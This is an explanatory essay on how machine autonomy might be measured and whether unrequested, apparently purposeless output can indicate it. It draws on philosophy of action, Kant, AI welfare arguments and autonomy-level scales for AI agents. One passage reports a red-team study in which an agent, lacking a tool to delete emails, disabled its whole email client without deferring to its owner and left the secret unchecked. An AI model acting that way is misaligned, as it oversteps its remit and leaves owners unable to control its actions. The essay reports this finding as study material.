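# Criteria for measuring machine autonomy, and whether purposeless output can indicate it

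## What people mean by machine autonomy and by purposeless output

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine operates, and perhaps chooses what to do, without people deciding for it. Engineers and philosophers often mean different things by the term. Johnson and Noorman (2014), whose work Tollon criticises, separate an engineering sense, in which a system acts without substantive human control, from a moral sense tied to human responsibility. The related word "agent" has no settled meaning either. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a tension between its uses in computing and philosophy, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, found no standard definition even within AI research. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for the user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which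 a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

People ask how autonomous a machine is partly because they want to keep it under control. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, argue that if a system can develop its own objectives, nobody should run it without responsible human oversight. Some accounts of moral status also give weight to agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) sets out the view that a being with desires can fare well or badly even if it is not conscious. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reject this view because they think consciousness is necessary.

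### One picture and five criteria

Suppose a designer asks a drawing program for twelve greeting cards and leaves it running overnight. The program finishes the cards by midnight, but in the morning the folder also holds a picture nobody asked for, of a lighthouse in a wheat field. A program of this kind can log every message, stroke and note, so the designer can learn a good deal about how it came to make the picture. Whether the log shows that the program is autonomous depends on which of five things she looks for.

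*Supervisory independence* is how far a system works without a person directing, approving or correcting it. Nobody was watching after midnight, so the program scores high for that night, and it would have scored just as high if it had drawn only the cards. This is the ordinary engineering meaning of autonomy. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) adopts a definition of this kind from Sapkota and colleagues: "the ability to function with minimal or no human intervention after deployment." Formosa and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that finds its own route and a toy car that moves only while someone works the remote control. Several scales of autonomy grade systems on this criterion alone. It does not measure skill, since a clumsy program can also run unattended all night.

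*Goal-directedness* is the extent to which the pursuit of some outcome explains a system's behaviour. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, by which a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it helps someone predict, understand or control its behaviour. A chess program passes because "it is trying to capture the queen" helps its opponent predict its moves. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep returning to any state of affairs, so "it aims at correct sums" adds nothing to a description of its circuits. The designer would look in the log for signs that the program corrected its drawing. The goal of an upright tower helps explain the strokes if the program erased and redrew a crooked tower until it stood straight, but not if it kept drawing regardless of the result.

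Formosa and colleagues would object that the goal-directedness of current AI is more apparent than real, because the systems work within objectives that their designers fixed in advance. This objection concerns where the goal came from, which should be a separate criterion because a system can very persistently pursue a goal that others set.

A *self-initiated action* is one whose start and content were neither requested by a person nor fixed by an outside trigger. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) uses the word "pro-activeness" for a similar property, taking the initiative instead of merely reacting. Dung contrasts animals, which act without being prompted, with a television, which is idle until someone switches it on, and ChatGPT, which acts only once someone has typed a prompt. At first sight, the lighthouse meets the condition on content, because no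 one mentioned lighthouses. Whether its start was self-initiated is harder to judge because of how the software works. The property also comes in degrees. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale of "volition" by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) that runs from complete dependence on prompts, through small subplans that the system starts itself, to self-directed activity that lasts across different settings.

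*Self-government* means acting on goals or standards that are the system's own and that it can assess and revise. It is the oldest sense of the word (the Greek means giving oneself the law), and writers set the bar at very different heights:

- In the three-level model that Adewumi and colleagues take from Zeigler (1990), a system reaches the top level when it develops its own objectives.
- Dung asks for enough learning that the system can acquire goals its designer did not intentionally give it. Cats, which pick up new preferences over their lives, do well on this.
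- Formosa and colleagues ask for much more: the agent sets its own ends, chooses among a worthwhile range of options, and can reflect critically on its values and change them.

By that last criterion, a picture of a lighthouse is very weak evidence of autonomy. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people formed by an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes "values" that the systems cannot critically revise. To make a case for autonomy, the designer would need a log showing that the program followed one standard for its pictures, found fault with it, and then worked to a different one. Even then, someone could ask whether training had also produced the fault-finding.

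Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing output that is both novel and learnable to an observer. Output is novel if, whatever the observer has learned so far, there is always later output that is harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the past output makes later output easier to predict. Whether a system meets both conditions depends on the observer. In their example, a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse finds the designs unfamiliar but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and a superintelligent alien understands them all but finds nothing new. Because the definition applies to a sequence of outputs, a single drawing of a lighthouse can't show whether a program is open-ended, but a program that just keeps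 drawing lighthouses doesn't meet the definition.

A system can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Adewumi and colleagues note that a thermostat is the usual example of the simplest kind of agent, which only follows fixed "if this, then that" rules. A thermostat can run for years without supervision, but it initiates nothing because it only responds to the room temperature, and the householder chooses the target temperature.

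A program that fills a canvas with randomly coloured dots needs no supervision either, and it will almost never produce the same canvas twice. It doesn't place the dots to achieve any outcome, so it is not goal-directed. Less obviously, it is not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television that shows only static. No two frames match, but once a viewer has learned the statistics of the static, she has nothing more to learn. If someone switches the set at intervals to an arbitrary new kind of noise, each switch surprises the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one, so the output is novel but no longer learnable.

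A coding agent may be assigned a long task, such as translating a large program from one programming language into another. It may work for hours with nobody checking, test its results and fix its own mistakes, so it rates high on supervisory independence and goal-directedness. But a person chose the task and started the work. The agent may show modest initiative in pursuing that person's goal by taking steps nobody listed, such as writing a small script to compare the old program with the new. It does not need to consider whether the translation is worth making, and it stops when the translation is finished.

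### The software behind such a picture

A *language model* is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions, and ordinary use does not change them. The text a model responds to is the *prompt*. The *system prompt* is a standing set of instructions that the operator places ahead of everything else, and its wording matters a great deal in experiments on undirected behaviour. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran models under a system prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The same prompt also told the model that it had to choose for itself what to explore, which is itself an instruction.

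A language model alone gives one response and stops. An *agent* is the whole deployed system, in which a language model is connected to tools and memory so that it acts over many steps. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of agents on a simulated island, uses the word this way. One component of the system keeps the agent going when it would otherwise halt. In the MIT study, controlling software opened each session with the single word "Begin" and sent an automatic message to *continue* whenever the model stopped. Neither message named a task. Szeider's software instead fed the final output of each cycle back in as the input to the next.

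A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*, and it loses that text when the software clears the context. *Memory files* store information outside the context so that the agent can read it later. Cloos and colleagues cleared the context every hour but kept the agent's workspace, which held one file for past events and another for knowledge and techniques. Since the weights never changed, an agent could carry over from one hour to the next only what was in files it could read again. Szeider gave his agents a database in which they could write, search and delete notes.

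If the program's notes from last week include "owner collects pictures of lighthouses", then its picture of a lighthouse has an ordinary explanation, and the designer supplied it. If the notes contain nothing like that, the lighthouse may still be a *training default*, something the model tends to produce when its instructions leave the choice open. Szeider's agents showed stable habits that differed from model to model. Szeider thought these habits likely reflected training data and architecture, and did not interpret them as genuine self-awareness.

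The continue loop makes it unclear whether the program started the lighthouse drawing itself. An automatic message set the program going again after the twelfth card, so on a strict reading the trigger came from outside and only the drawing's content was unprompted. But if the agent is the whole deployed system, the loop is part of it and the trigger came from inside. Dung counts video-game characters as able to start their own behaviour, and a loop in the game's software drives those too. So part of the dispute over whether such agents start anything depends on what counts as part of the system. The content of the action is the better place to look for evidence, because a bare "continue" does not tell the program to draw a lighthouse.

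### Three things that people call purposeless

People can easily confuse output that nobody requested with output that has no purpose. Output can lack a purpose in at least three ways, and whether it indicates autonomy depends on which of them applies.

*Uninstructed output* is output whose purpose no person set, though it may still have a goal. The lighthouse drawing counts if neither the request for cards nor the program's notes led to it, even if the program drew it as a sample for a future customer. Uninstructed output is most relevant to self-initiated action, but it is weak evidence of such action until someone has ruled out a training default as the cause.

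Cloos and colleagues use *autotelic activity* to mean activity pursued for its own sake, organised by goals that serve no further purpose. Someone skipping stones across a pond, for example, may try hard for a sixth bounce without wanting anything further from it. Suppose the log shows that the program set itself a rule, to draw a lighthouse in exactly nine straight lines, and threw away every attempt that needed ten. That would be good evidence of goal-directedness and, since nobody supplied the rule, some evidence of self-initiated action. It would not amount to self-government, which also requires the ability to assess and revise the rule.

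"Autotelic" has another meaning in machine learning. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. It defines a goal as a compact representation of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Such an agent invents its own goals, but its designers built it to do so in order that it would explore and collect skills, so the activity as a whole has a further purpose. This report uses "autotelic" in the older sense and treats the machine-learning sense as the generation of goals.

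*Aimless output* is output that no goal organises, such as random noise. It is not evidence of goal-directedness or self-government. If the lighthouse were a chance arrangement of random dots, the designer would have learned only that the program ran without her. Aimless output can also be instructed, as when someone requests random numbers for a lottery.

### Defining criteria and signs

A *defining criterion* is part of what a given sense of autonomy means, so observing that a system meets it settles whether the system is autonomous in that sense. For example, if supervisory independence means working without a person directing, approving or correcting, then a system that worked through a night when nobody did any of those things was independent in that sense that night. A *sign* is something that turns up more often when the property is present than when it is absent, as fever does with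 infection, so observing one only makes autonomy more likely.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* treats planning, memory and introspection in this second way. It links them to several levels of agency and holds that, although they might be neither necessary nor sufficient for any of those levels, agency becomes more probable as a system acquires more of them. The strength of a sign depends on how much more often it appears in systems that have the ability in question than in systems that lack it. Suppose programs that can revise their own standards leave an unrequested picture on nine nights out of ten. If programs without that ability leave one equally often, the picture is not evidence either way. If they leave one on only one night in ten, finding a picture multiplies the odds that the program has the ability by nine.

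The lighthouse can therefore be conclusive evidence of unsupervised operation but nearly worthless as evidence of self-government. The time it was made shows that nobody was supervising. It is at best a sign of self-government, and the designer cannot say how strong a sign until she knows what programs that plainly lack self-government produce under the same loop and prompt.

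## Philosophical arguments about action without a purpose

The designer who finds a lighthouse among her greeting cards may reason that, since the picture is no use to her, the program must have drawn it for itself. Her argument has five steps:

1. A tool's activity serves the ends of the people behind it.
2. The lighthouse serves none of those people's ends.
3. So the program was not acting as a tool when it drew the lighthouse.
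4. Activity that serves nobody else's ends serves the ends of whatever carries it out.
5. So the program has ends of its own.

The conclusion follows only if "the people behind it" includes everyone who contributed to the program, such as the company that trained the model and whoever wrote the system prompt. Otherwise the picture might still serve a purpose for someone other than the designer.

The same reasoning works well for people. If an employee hands in twelve cards and an oil painting of a lighthouse, her manager will conclude that she wanted to paint a lighthouse, and he will nearly always be right. But he already knows that employees want things, so he only has to infer what this employee wanted. The designer doesn't know whether her program wants anything, and she is trying to infer that from the picture too.

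### Three rival explanations

The claim that tools serve the ends of the people behind them holds only for tools that work. A printer with a worn roller feeds out blank sheets that are useless to everyone, but nobody thinks the printer has ends of its own. A similar fault could have produced the lighthouse picture. If the software counts the cards from zero instead of one, it will request a thirteenth picture with an empty description, and an image generator will still draw something in response.

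In that case the designer's request caused the lighthouse, but in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Donald Davidson's well-known example of this pattern. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he didn't let go intentionally.

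Chance also affects what a program draws. The software around a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same program in the same state might draw a windmill tomorrow, or nothing. This is why Kyle Jennings's standard definition of creative autonomy excludes randomness as the source of a system's choices. But chance alone is a poor explanation for a well-formed drawing of a lighthouse, because random strokes almost never make a tower with a lamp on top.

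A training default, like the habits of Szeider's agents, explains the well-formed picture better. The model learned from many human pictures and captions, and lighthouses are a favourite subject of amateur painters, so a model with a free choice may tend towards them. This tendency is not a malfunction, and a developer can train it into a model without meaning to. The designer can check for a default by running the same model for other owners, with different notes and jobs, and counting how many of its pictures show lighthouses.

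The remaining possibility is that somebody invited the picture, in which case it did serve a person's purpose. The system prompt might describe the program as "an imaginative artist who loves to surprise people", and the designer may never have read that sentence because the company that sells the program wrote it. An invitation can also be much less obvious. A model that receives the message "continue" when its work is finished has to produce some reply, and a drawing program can do little except draw. To test for an invitation, the designer would reword the prompt, or tell the program that it may stop, and see whether the pictures stop.

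These explanations often work together, which makes them harder to rule out than they seem individually. For example, a prompt may leave a detail unspecified, training makes some ways of filling it in more likely than others, and chance determines whether the result is a lighthouse or a windmill. Finding no bug in the code therefore doesn't show that the output had a purpose.

An observer may also be too quick to see a purpose in an action. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, holds that people readily explain habitual, skilled and emotional acts, including their own, as things done for reasons, and that many of these explanations are illusions. Tidoni, Merritt and Adeyemi (2025), in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, describe a tendency to perceive ambiguous actions as internally driven, and examine how healthy people tell intentional from unintentional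 movements of a finger attached to a pulling device. Both works concern how people see human behaviour. People probably see a drawing program that writes fluent English in the same way, but neither work tests this.

Asking what would have happened under different circumstances is a better way to find out whether the picture had a purpose than judging by its appearance. Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda and could get both at Gus the Barber's, but he goes only for the haircut. Some philosophers identify the reason a person acted on by asking what the person would have done if the facts had been different. For example, Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, and not because it is delicious, if she would have eaten it without the taste but not without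 the health benefit.

Perhaps the program drew the lighthouse as a sample for a customer in a seaside town. The designer can test this, which is seldom possible with people. She can restore the program to its state at midnight and delete every mention of the customer. If it still draws a lighthouse, it wasn't drawing for the customer. If she instead changes the customer's address to an alpine village and the program draws a mountain, it probably was.

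### What the picture adds to the odds

The effect of these rival explanations can be put in numbers. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real system. Let "autonomous" mean self-governing, and say that before the designer opens the folder she thinks there is a 10% chance that her program is autonomous. She thinks an autonomous program would leave an unrequested picture on 90% of nights. But because of bugs, defaults and inviting prompts, she thinks a program with no autonomy at all would leave one on 80% of nights. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should hold after finding the picture:

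(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 0.11

Her estimate of the probability that the program is autonomous has risen from 10% to about 11%. The change is small because the picture was almost certain to appear if the program was autonomous and only slightly less likely to appear if it wasn't.

Suppose she adds controls. She fixes the counter, removes anything from the prompt that could be read as an invitation, and ignores any subject that the same model also draws for other owners. If the program is not autonomous, pictures that pass these controls appear on only 10% of nights. If an autonomous program would still produce one on 90% of nights, the calculation becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), which is 50%. The controls account for the entire change, since the picture could be the same lighthouse.

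Strict controls could weaken this result because they may also exclude pictures that an autonomous program would have drawn, since such a program might like lighthouses too. If the 90% falls to 45% while the other figure stays at 10%, the result drops from 50% to 33%. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who began at 1% would reach only about 8% on the evidence that took the designer to 50%, so two people who agree on every control can still disagree about the program.

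### Idle action in people

Even if the designer rules out all the rival explanations, her argument still depends on the claim that activity which serves nobody else must serve whoever does it. This is doubtful even for humans, who drum their fingers, doodle and kick tables.

Action without a purpose is hard to explain under the most widely accepted theory of action, the causal theory that Davidson pioneered. In the theory's classic form, a person acts intentionally when a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it together explain and cause what she does. A person who drums her fingers doesn't seem to have an end, or a belief about how drumming would achieve it.

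Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the questioner wants a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that" or if the movement was involuntary. It still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason." Anscombe compared this to answering "None" when somebody asks how much money is in your pocket, which is a valid question even though the answer is zero. So a doodle can be intentional even if the person had no reason to draw it.

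Anscombe put two limits on the answer "for no particular reason". First, it doesn't always make sense. In her example, a man finds all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully over the roof. If he says he did it for no particular reason, we still can't understand him, even though we know what his words mean. Second, it can't be the only answer people ever give. If nobody ever acted for a reason, there would be no question "Why?" that asks for one, and no intentional action.

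Both limits weaken the designer's argument. The lighthouse took several hundred strokes in a sensible order, so it is more like the books on the roof than like a doodle. The more elaborate an action is, the harder it is to believe that it was done for no reason, so she should look for a cause she has missed. And if idle acts make sense only against a background of acts done for reasons, the best evidence that the program acts at all is the greeting cards, which it planned, checked and finished for an obvious purpose.

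O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison with the empty pocket fails. "How much money?" doesn't presuppose that there is any, so "none" answers it, but "Why are you raising your hand?" presupposes a reason. "No reason" therefore corrects a mistake in the question, much as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects someone who asks why you stole them. If she is right, some intentional actions fall outside Anscombe's question. O'Brien considers the reply that the question still applies because the answer draws on the agent's special knowledge of what she is doing. She objects that this knowledge would then be what marks an action as intentional, and the question would add nothing.

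Her own explanation is that adult humans have sophisticated rational capacities and are sensitive to plans, morals and other people, so they usually act only when something recommends the action to them. Idle drumming is therefore unusual for such an agent, but it is not defective as an action. We call the drumming idle because we already know from other evidence that the drummer can act for reasons.

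The designer could also ask the program Anscombe's question, "Why?", and it might well reply, "No particular reason, I just felt like it." A person who says this is usually reporting something she knows without observing herself since, as Anscombe noted, people can say what they are doing without looking. But a language model is trained on text in which people often say such things, so it could produce the sentence with or without such knowledge. The designer would therefore need to apply the same controls to the reply as to the picture.

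Harry Frankfurt, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), set a lower bar for counting a movement as an action, one that programs have a better chance of meeting. He thought a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening. She need not have started it deliberately, and she need not intervene as long as she is ready to. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the speed may never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance. Frankfurt applied the same idea to spiders. A spider walking across a table is acting, but not if a boy produces the same movements by pulling strings tied to its legs.

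This kind of guidance doesn't require reflection, or even attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of idle, unnoticed finger movements that may be meant to release a candy wrapper, and calls such behaviour "action" in a fairly weak sense. Much behaviour that looks purposeless may likewise have a small goal that nobody noticed.

A drawing program that redraws a crooked tower might pass Frankfurt's test, because something is guiding its strokes, but that guidance may not be the program's own. Frankfurt noted that a person's pupils widen purposefully when the light fades, although a mechanism inside her is widening them and she is not. The corrections to the tower might likewise come from a separate piece of software that straightens all vertical lines. This objection is weaker than it would be for a person if the whole deployed system counts as the agent, because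 the straightening software is then part of the agent. Readiness to intervene is also a problematic test. A patient whose physiotherapist is gently lifting his arm could stop the movement whenever he liked, but the lifting is still the physiotherapist's action. Similarly, a program that could have refused to draw did not necessarily decide to draw. In either case, guidance at the level of a spider's is evidence of goal-directedness but falls far short of self-government.

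Other philosophers have argued that some actions have no intention behind them at all. O'Shaughnessy's *The Will* (2008, first published in 1980) devotes a chapter to what he calls sub-intentionality. The usual example is a reader whose tongue wanders around her mouth while her mind is on the page. Hornett (2024), in *Are there subintentional actions?*, gives fiddling with one's hair and adjusting one's posture as examples, and explains that a sub-intentional action would be one that isn't intentional under any description. Someone who unintentionally alerts a burglar by flipping a switch doesn't meet this condition, because alerting him and flipping the switch are the same action, and she flipped the switch intentionally. The wandering tongue does meet it, because there is no description under which the reader moves it intentionally.

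We recognise a reader's idle tongue movements as hers, and as unnoticed, because she notices and intends so much else. There is no agreed way to tell which of its operations a program notices, so the lighthouse it drew is hard to classify as the same kind of act. The full record of its strokes doesn't help, because the software records everything alike.

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *Arational Actions* (1991), argued that some acts are intentional even though people don't do them for a reason, and that being in the grip of an emotion explains these acts better than any belief and desire. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, by Scarantino and Nielsen, gives two examples: kicking a table out of anger, and gouging out the eyes in someone's picture out of hatred. A woman who gouges the picture doesn't believe that she is hurting anyone. A defender of the causal theory can answer that she did have a reason,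 because she wanted to gouge the picture, and Davidson allowed that such a want is sometimes the only reason a person has. Either way, the example applies to the lighthouse only if we suppose that the program has emotions, which is a much bigger claim than the one the example was meant to support.

Of the philosophical traditions, Chinese Daoism gives the most support to the designer's hunch that purposeless output can indicate autonomy. Its ideal of *wuwei*, often translated as "nonaction", is a way of acting that the encyclopedia describes as neither involuntary nor goal-oriented. On one reading of the *Daode Jing*, it is the highest form of human agency, so a lack of purpose would be an achievement. The standard illustration is Butcher Ding, who carves an ox without effort because he no longer thinks about what he is doing. But his carving still serves a purpose, since he does it for his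 lord. His skill also took years of practice, and someone who saw only one effortless cut could not tell whether it came from skill or luck.

Pacherie warns against relying too heavily on any of these human cases. She writes that philosophers have tended to treat human intentional action as the model, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. A program might be an agent in some modest way that has little in common with doodling or rage. The human cases are still enough to refute the claim that an activity must serve somebody, but they give the designer nothing usable in its place, because in each of them the person was plainly an agent before she did anything idle.

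### Kant's "purposiveness without purpose"

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant used the phrase "purposiveness without purpose" to explain what happens when someone finds a thing beautiful. A tulip looks as if its parts had been arranged to fit together, and a person can admire its form without thinking of anything the arrangement is for. The phrase comes up often in discussions of art and can sound like a description of what the designer found, but Kant was describing how a person judges a beautiful thing.

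Kant is describing how a viewer judges an object, which doesn't establish whether its maker was autonomous, and the tulip may have no maker. The designer could find the lighthouse beautiful in Kant's sense whether it was drawn by a free artist or a miscounting loop.

Kant also considered objects that have a purpose we don't know. Ancient burial mounds contain stone tools with a hole in them, as if for a handle. Nobody can say what the tools were for, but we don't judge them beautiful on that account, because once we see them as tools we assume they had some use. Similarly, a designer who can't tell what an unexplained picture is for can't conclude from this that it has no purpose.

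Kant thought that, strictly speaking, we should call something art only if a being produced it through freedom, by a choice grounded in reason. People call a honeycomb a work of art, but only by analogy, since bees build by instinct. So we have to know something about the maker before we can call a product art, however regular or lovely it is.

### Whose goals are they?

The designer may not need the claim that all activity serves somebody. She might have independent evidence that the program was pursuing a goal, such as forty discarded drafts of the same tower. She would then need to show that the goal was the program's own, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

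Pim Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, argued that the body is what distinguishes a being with its own goals from a machine that merely works without help. A living thing has to keep its temperature, energy and chemistry within limits or it dies, and this is why its goals matter to it. A robot that fetches coffee has no comparable stake in the task, and more skill or less supervision wouldn't give it one.

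In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde similarly define an agent as a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is itself a source of its interactions with them, and can succeed or fail by norms that arise from its own need to keep going. A bacterium swimming towards sugar qualifies. Some directions are wrong for it because they would lead it to starve.

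On this definition, the lighthouse drawing is very weak evidence of autonomy. The program runs on mains electricity whatever it draws, so making a purposeless picture does not help it keep running. A program that had to sell pictures to pay for its own computing would be a more interesting case, though one could object that its operator wrote the payment rule and could cancel it. Biological accounts of this kind give a clear reason why a bacterium has goals and a thermostat doesn't. But they may simply make life part of the definition, and a being that never had to struggle to survive might still have goals of its own.

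According to Adewumi and colleagues, Wolfhart Totschnig defines autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) as the ability to decide one's own goals, and argues that an AI could change the goal people originally gave it. His opponents think a sufficiently rational machine would protect its final goal, because abandoning that goal would be a poor way to achieve it. Totschnig answers that a machine with a general understanding of the world could come to see its goal differently as that understanding grew. It is an open question whether he is right about future machines, but even if he is, a single picture can't show that a machine's goal has changed.

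Paul Formosa's *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021) compares robot autonomy with philosophers' theories of human autonomy, and Adewumi and colleagues draw on it to summarize two kinds of theory. On *procedural* theories, a person is autonomous when she acts on desires that she wants to have, whatever those desires are. A smoker who is happy to smoke meets this standard, but one who hates her craving does not meet it when she lights up. On *substantive* theories, a person must also act from the right values or from valid norms. Critics object that nobody has settled which values those are. Kant's theory of autonomy, which is separate from his remarks about tulips, is substantive because it requires a person to act on universal moral principle and not on desire.

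A drawing program that tends to draw lighthouses could come close to the procedural standard only if it had some attitude towards that tendency and could act on that attitude. It is further from meeting the substantive standard, and a picture of a lighthouse has no bearing on whether it does, because a fondness for lighthouses is not a moral value.

Human goals have outside causes, just as a program's goals come from training. This is a good reply to most people's first objection, that a trained goal can't be the program's own. Adewumi and colleagues want to keep AI systems under human oversight, but they accept that genes and environment condition what people aim at, and they conclude that autonomy is a matter of degree. A woman who grew up in a lighthouse keeper's family may paint lighthouses all her life, yet few people would say the paintings express her parents' goals rather than her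 own. Relational theories of autonomy go further and hold that autonomy exists within a person's ties to others and dependence on them.

The reply answers the simple objection, because if any outside cause disqualified a goal, no human would have goals of her own. But it does not address the difference that Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore point to, which is what a person can do with her goals once she has them. The lighthouse keeper's daughter can ask herself whether she still likes lighthouses, decide that she has only been pleasing her father, and take up portraits. Someone whose upbringing left her unable to ask that question would be less autonomous, even though her goals came from the same kind of source.

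If the model draws lighthouses for everyone as a training default, the picture isn't evidence of self-government. But the default doesn't prove that the program lacks self-government, just as a family taste for lighthouses doesn't prove that the daughter lacks it. The designer would have to test for it another way, such as by giving the program a good reason to stop drawing lighthouses and observing how it responds.

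### Agency and moral status

If a program had goals of its own, it might matter morally what people do to it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, develops this idea. It describes two routes to moral status, consciousness and robust agency. Robust agency is the ability to pursue goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps with the further ability to reflect on them or assess them rationally. The argument from robust agency has a moral premise, that such agency may be enough for a being to matter for its own sake, and a factual premise, that some AI systems may soon have the features it requires. Long and his colleagues don't claim to have established either premise. They conclude that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future, and that companies should acknowledge the issue,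 start assessing their systems and prepare policies.

They do not infer that any existing system is conscious or has moral status, and their argument does not support that inference from a single piece of odd behaviour. A designer who accepts the route through agency, which Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore do not accept, still has to resolve every earlier difficulty first. Her lighthouse bears on the program's moral status only to the extent that it makes robust agency more likely, which it hardly does without controls.

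## Scales that grade autonomy by how much people supervise

A level scale grades a machine by how independent it is of human supervision. Its designers list the ways a person and a machine can divide a job, arrange them from full human control to none, and number them. An assessor then picks the description that best fits the machine. The numbers only give an order, so a machine at level 4 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 2.

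*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that companies build for their own use, traces these scales to the ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it. The best-known scale is the driving standard SAE J3016, whose six levels run from a car with no automation to one that needs no driver. Several scales for AI agents copy SAE J3016.

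### Current scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each level is named after the role left to the user. The paper illustrates the levels with a hypothetical agent that has the same model and tools at every level. Its user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

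| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work. The user can take over at any point. | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for advice. The user can request changes but not take over. | Gemini Deep Research |
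| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its log or shut it down. | The AI Scientist |

The model and tools are the same in every row, so the rows differ only because of the developer's decisions. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator, but does sums in the background all day, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

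The proposed test fits this definition awkwardly because it measures how much help an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and grades it level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator lets a user give approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. A very capable agent whose developer makes it consult the user at every step might still pass the first round.

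Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to artificial teammates of all kinds:

- L0: a factory arm repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing.
- L1: a grammar checker suggests corrections that the user can accept.
- L2: a robot vacuum cleans a room alone but needs help with new obstacles.
- L3: a surgical robot closes a wound and calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding.
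- L4: a warehouse robot runs continuously, but supervisors can override it.
- L5: a digital agronomist manages a farm from planting to harvest without oversight.

Mirsky says a fully autonomous agent may generate and revise goals, but also assumes that every agent above L0 sticks to a "persistent mission". Because an L5 agent has no other instructions, it could disobey only by rejecting that mission. An agent that manages a farm without ever questioning the farm's purpose can therefore reach L5, the top of the scale.

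Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, applied Mirsky's scale to agents that twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break. The agents ran continuously, had unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines, and could edit their own operating instructions. Despite these permissions, Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents appeared to operate at L2, because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owners. One agent, trying to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting emails. An L3 agent would have handed the problem back to its owner, but this one disabled its entire email client and did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone.

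Mirsky co-wrote *Agents of Chaos*, so a misreading of the scale is unlikely to explain the low grade. The grade is low because the scale mixes permission with ability. An owner can permit an agent to do anything, but that doesn't make the agent able to recognise its own limits.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, avoids this mixture by giving every system two grades. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what the system can do. A C1 system returns a result when someone calls it, a C3 system completes tasks that people define, and a C5 system can run an entire operation. The allowed level, from A1 to A5, describes what the organisation lets the system do. At A1 people start each action, at A3 they supervise the work, and at A5 they only set policies. The allowed level may not exceed the capability level,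 so a C3 system can go no higher than A3, but the organisation can choose a lower level.

The company has done so with two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is rated C3, but the company runs it at A2, where it may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

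### METR's time horizon

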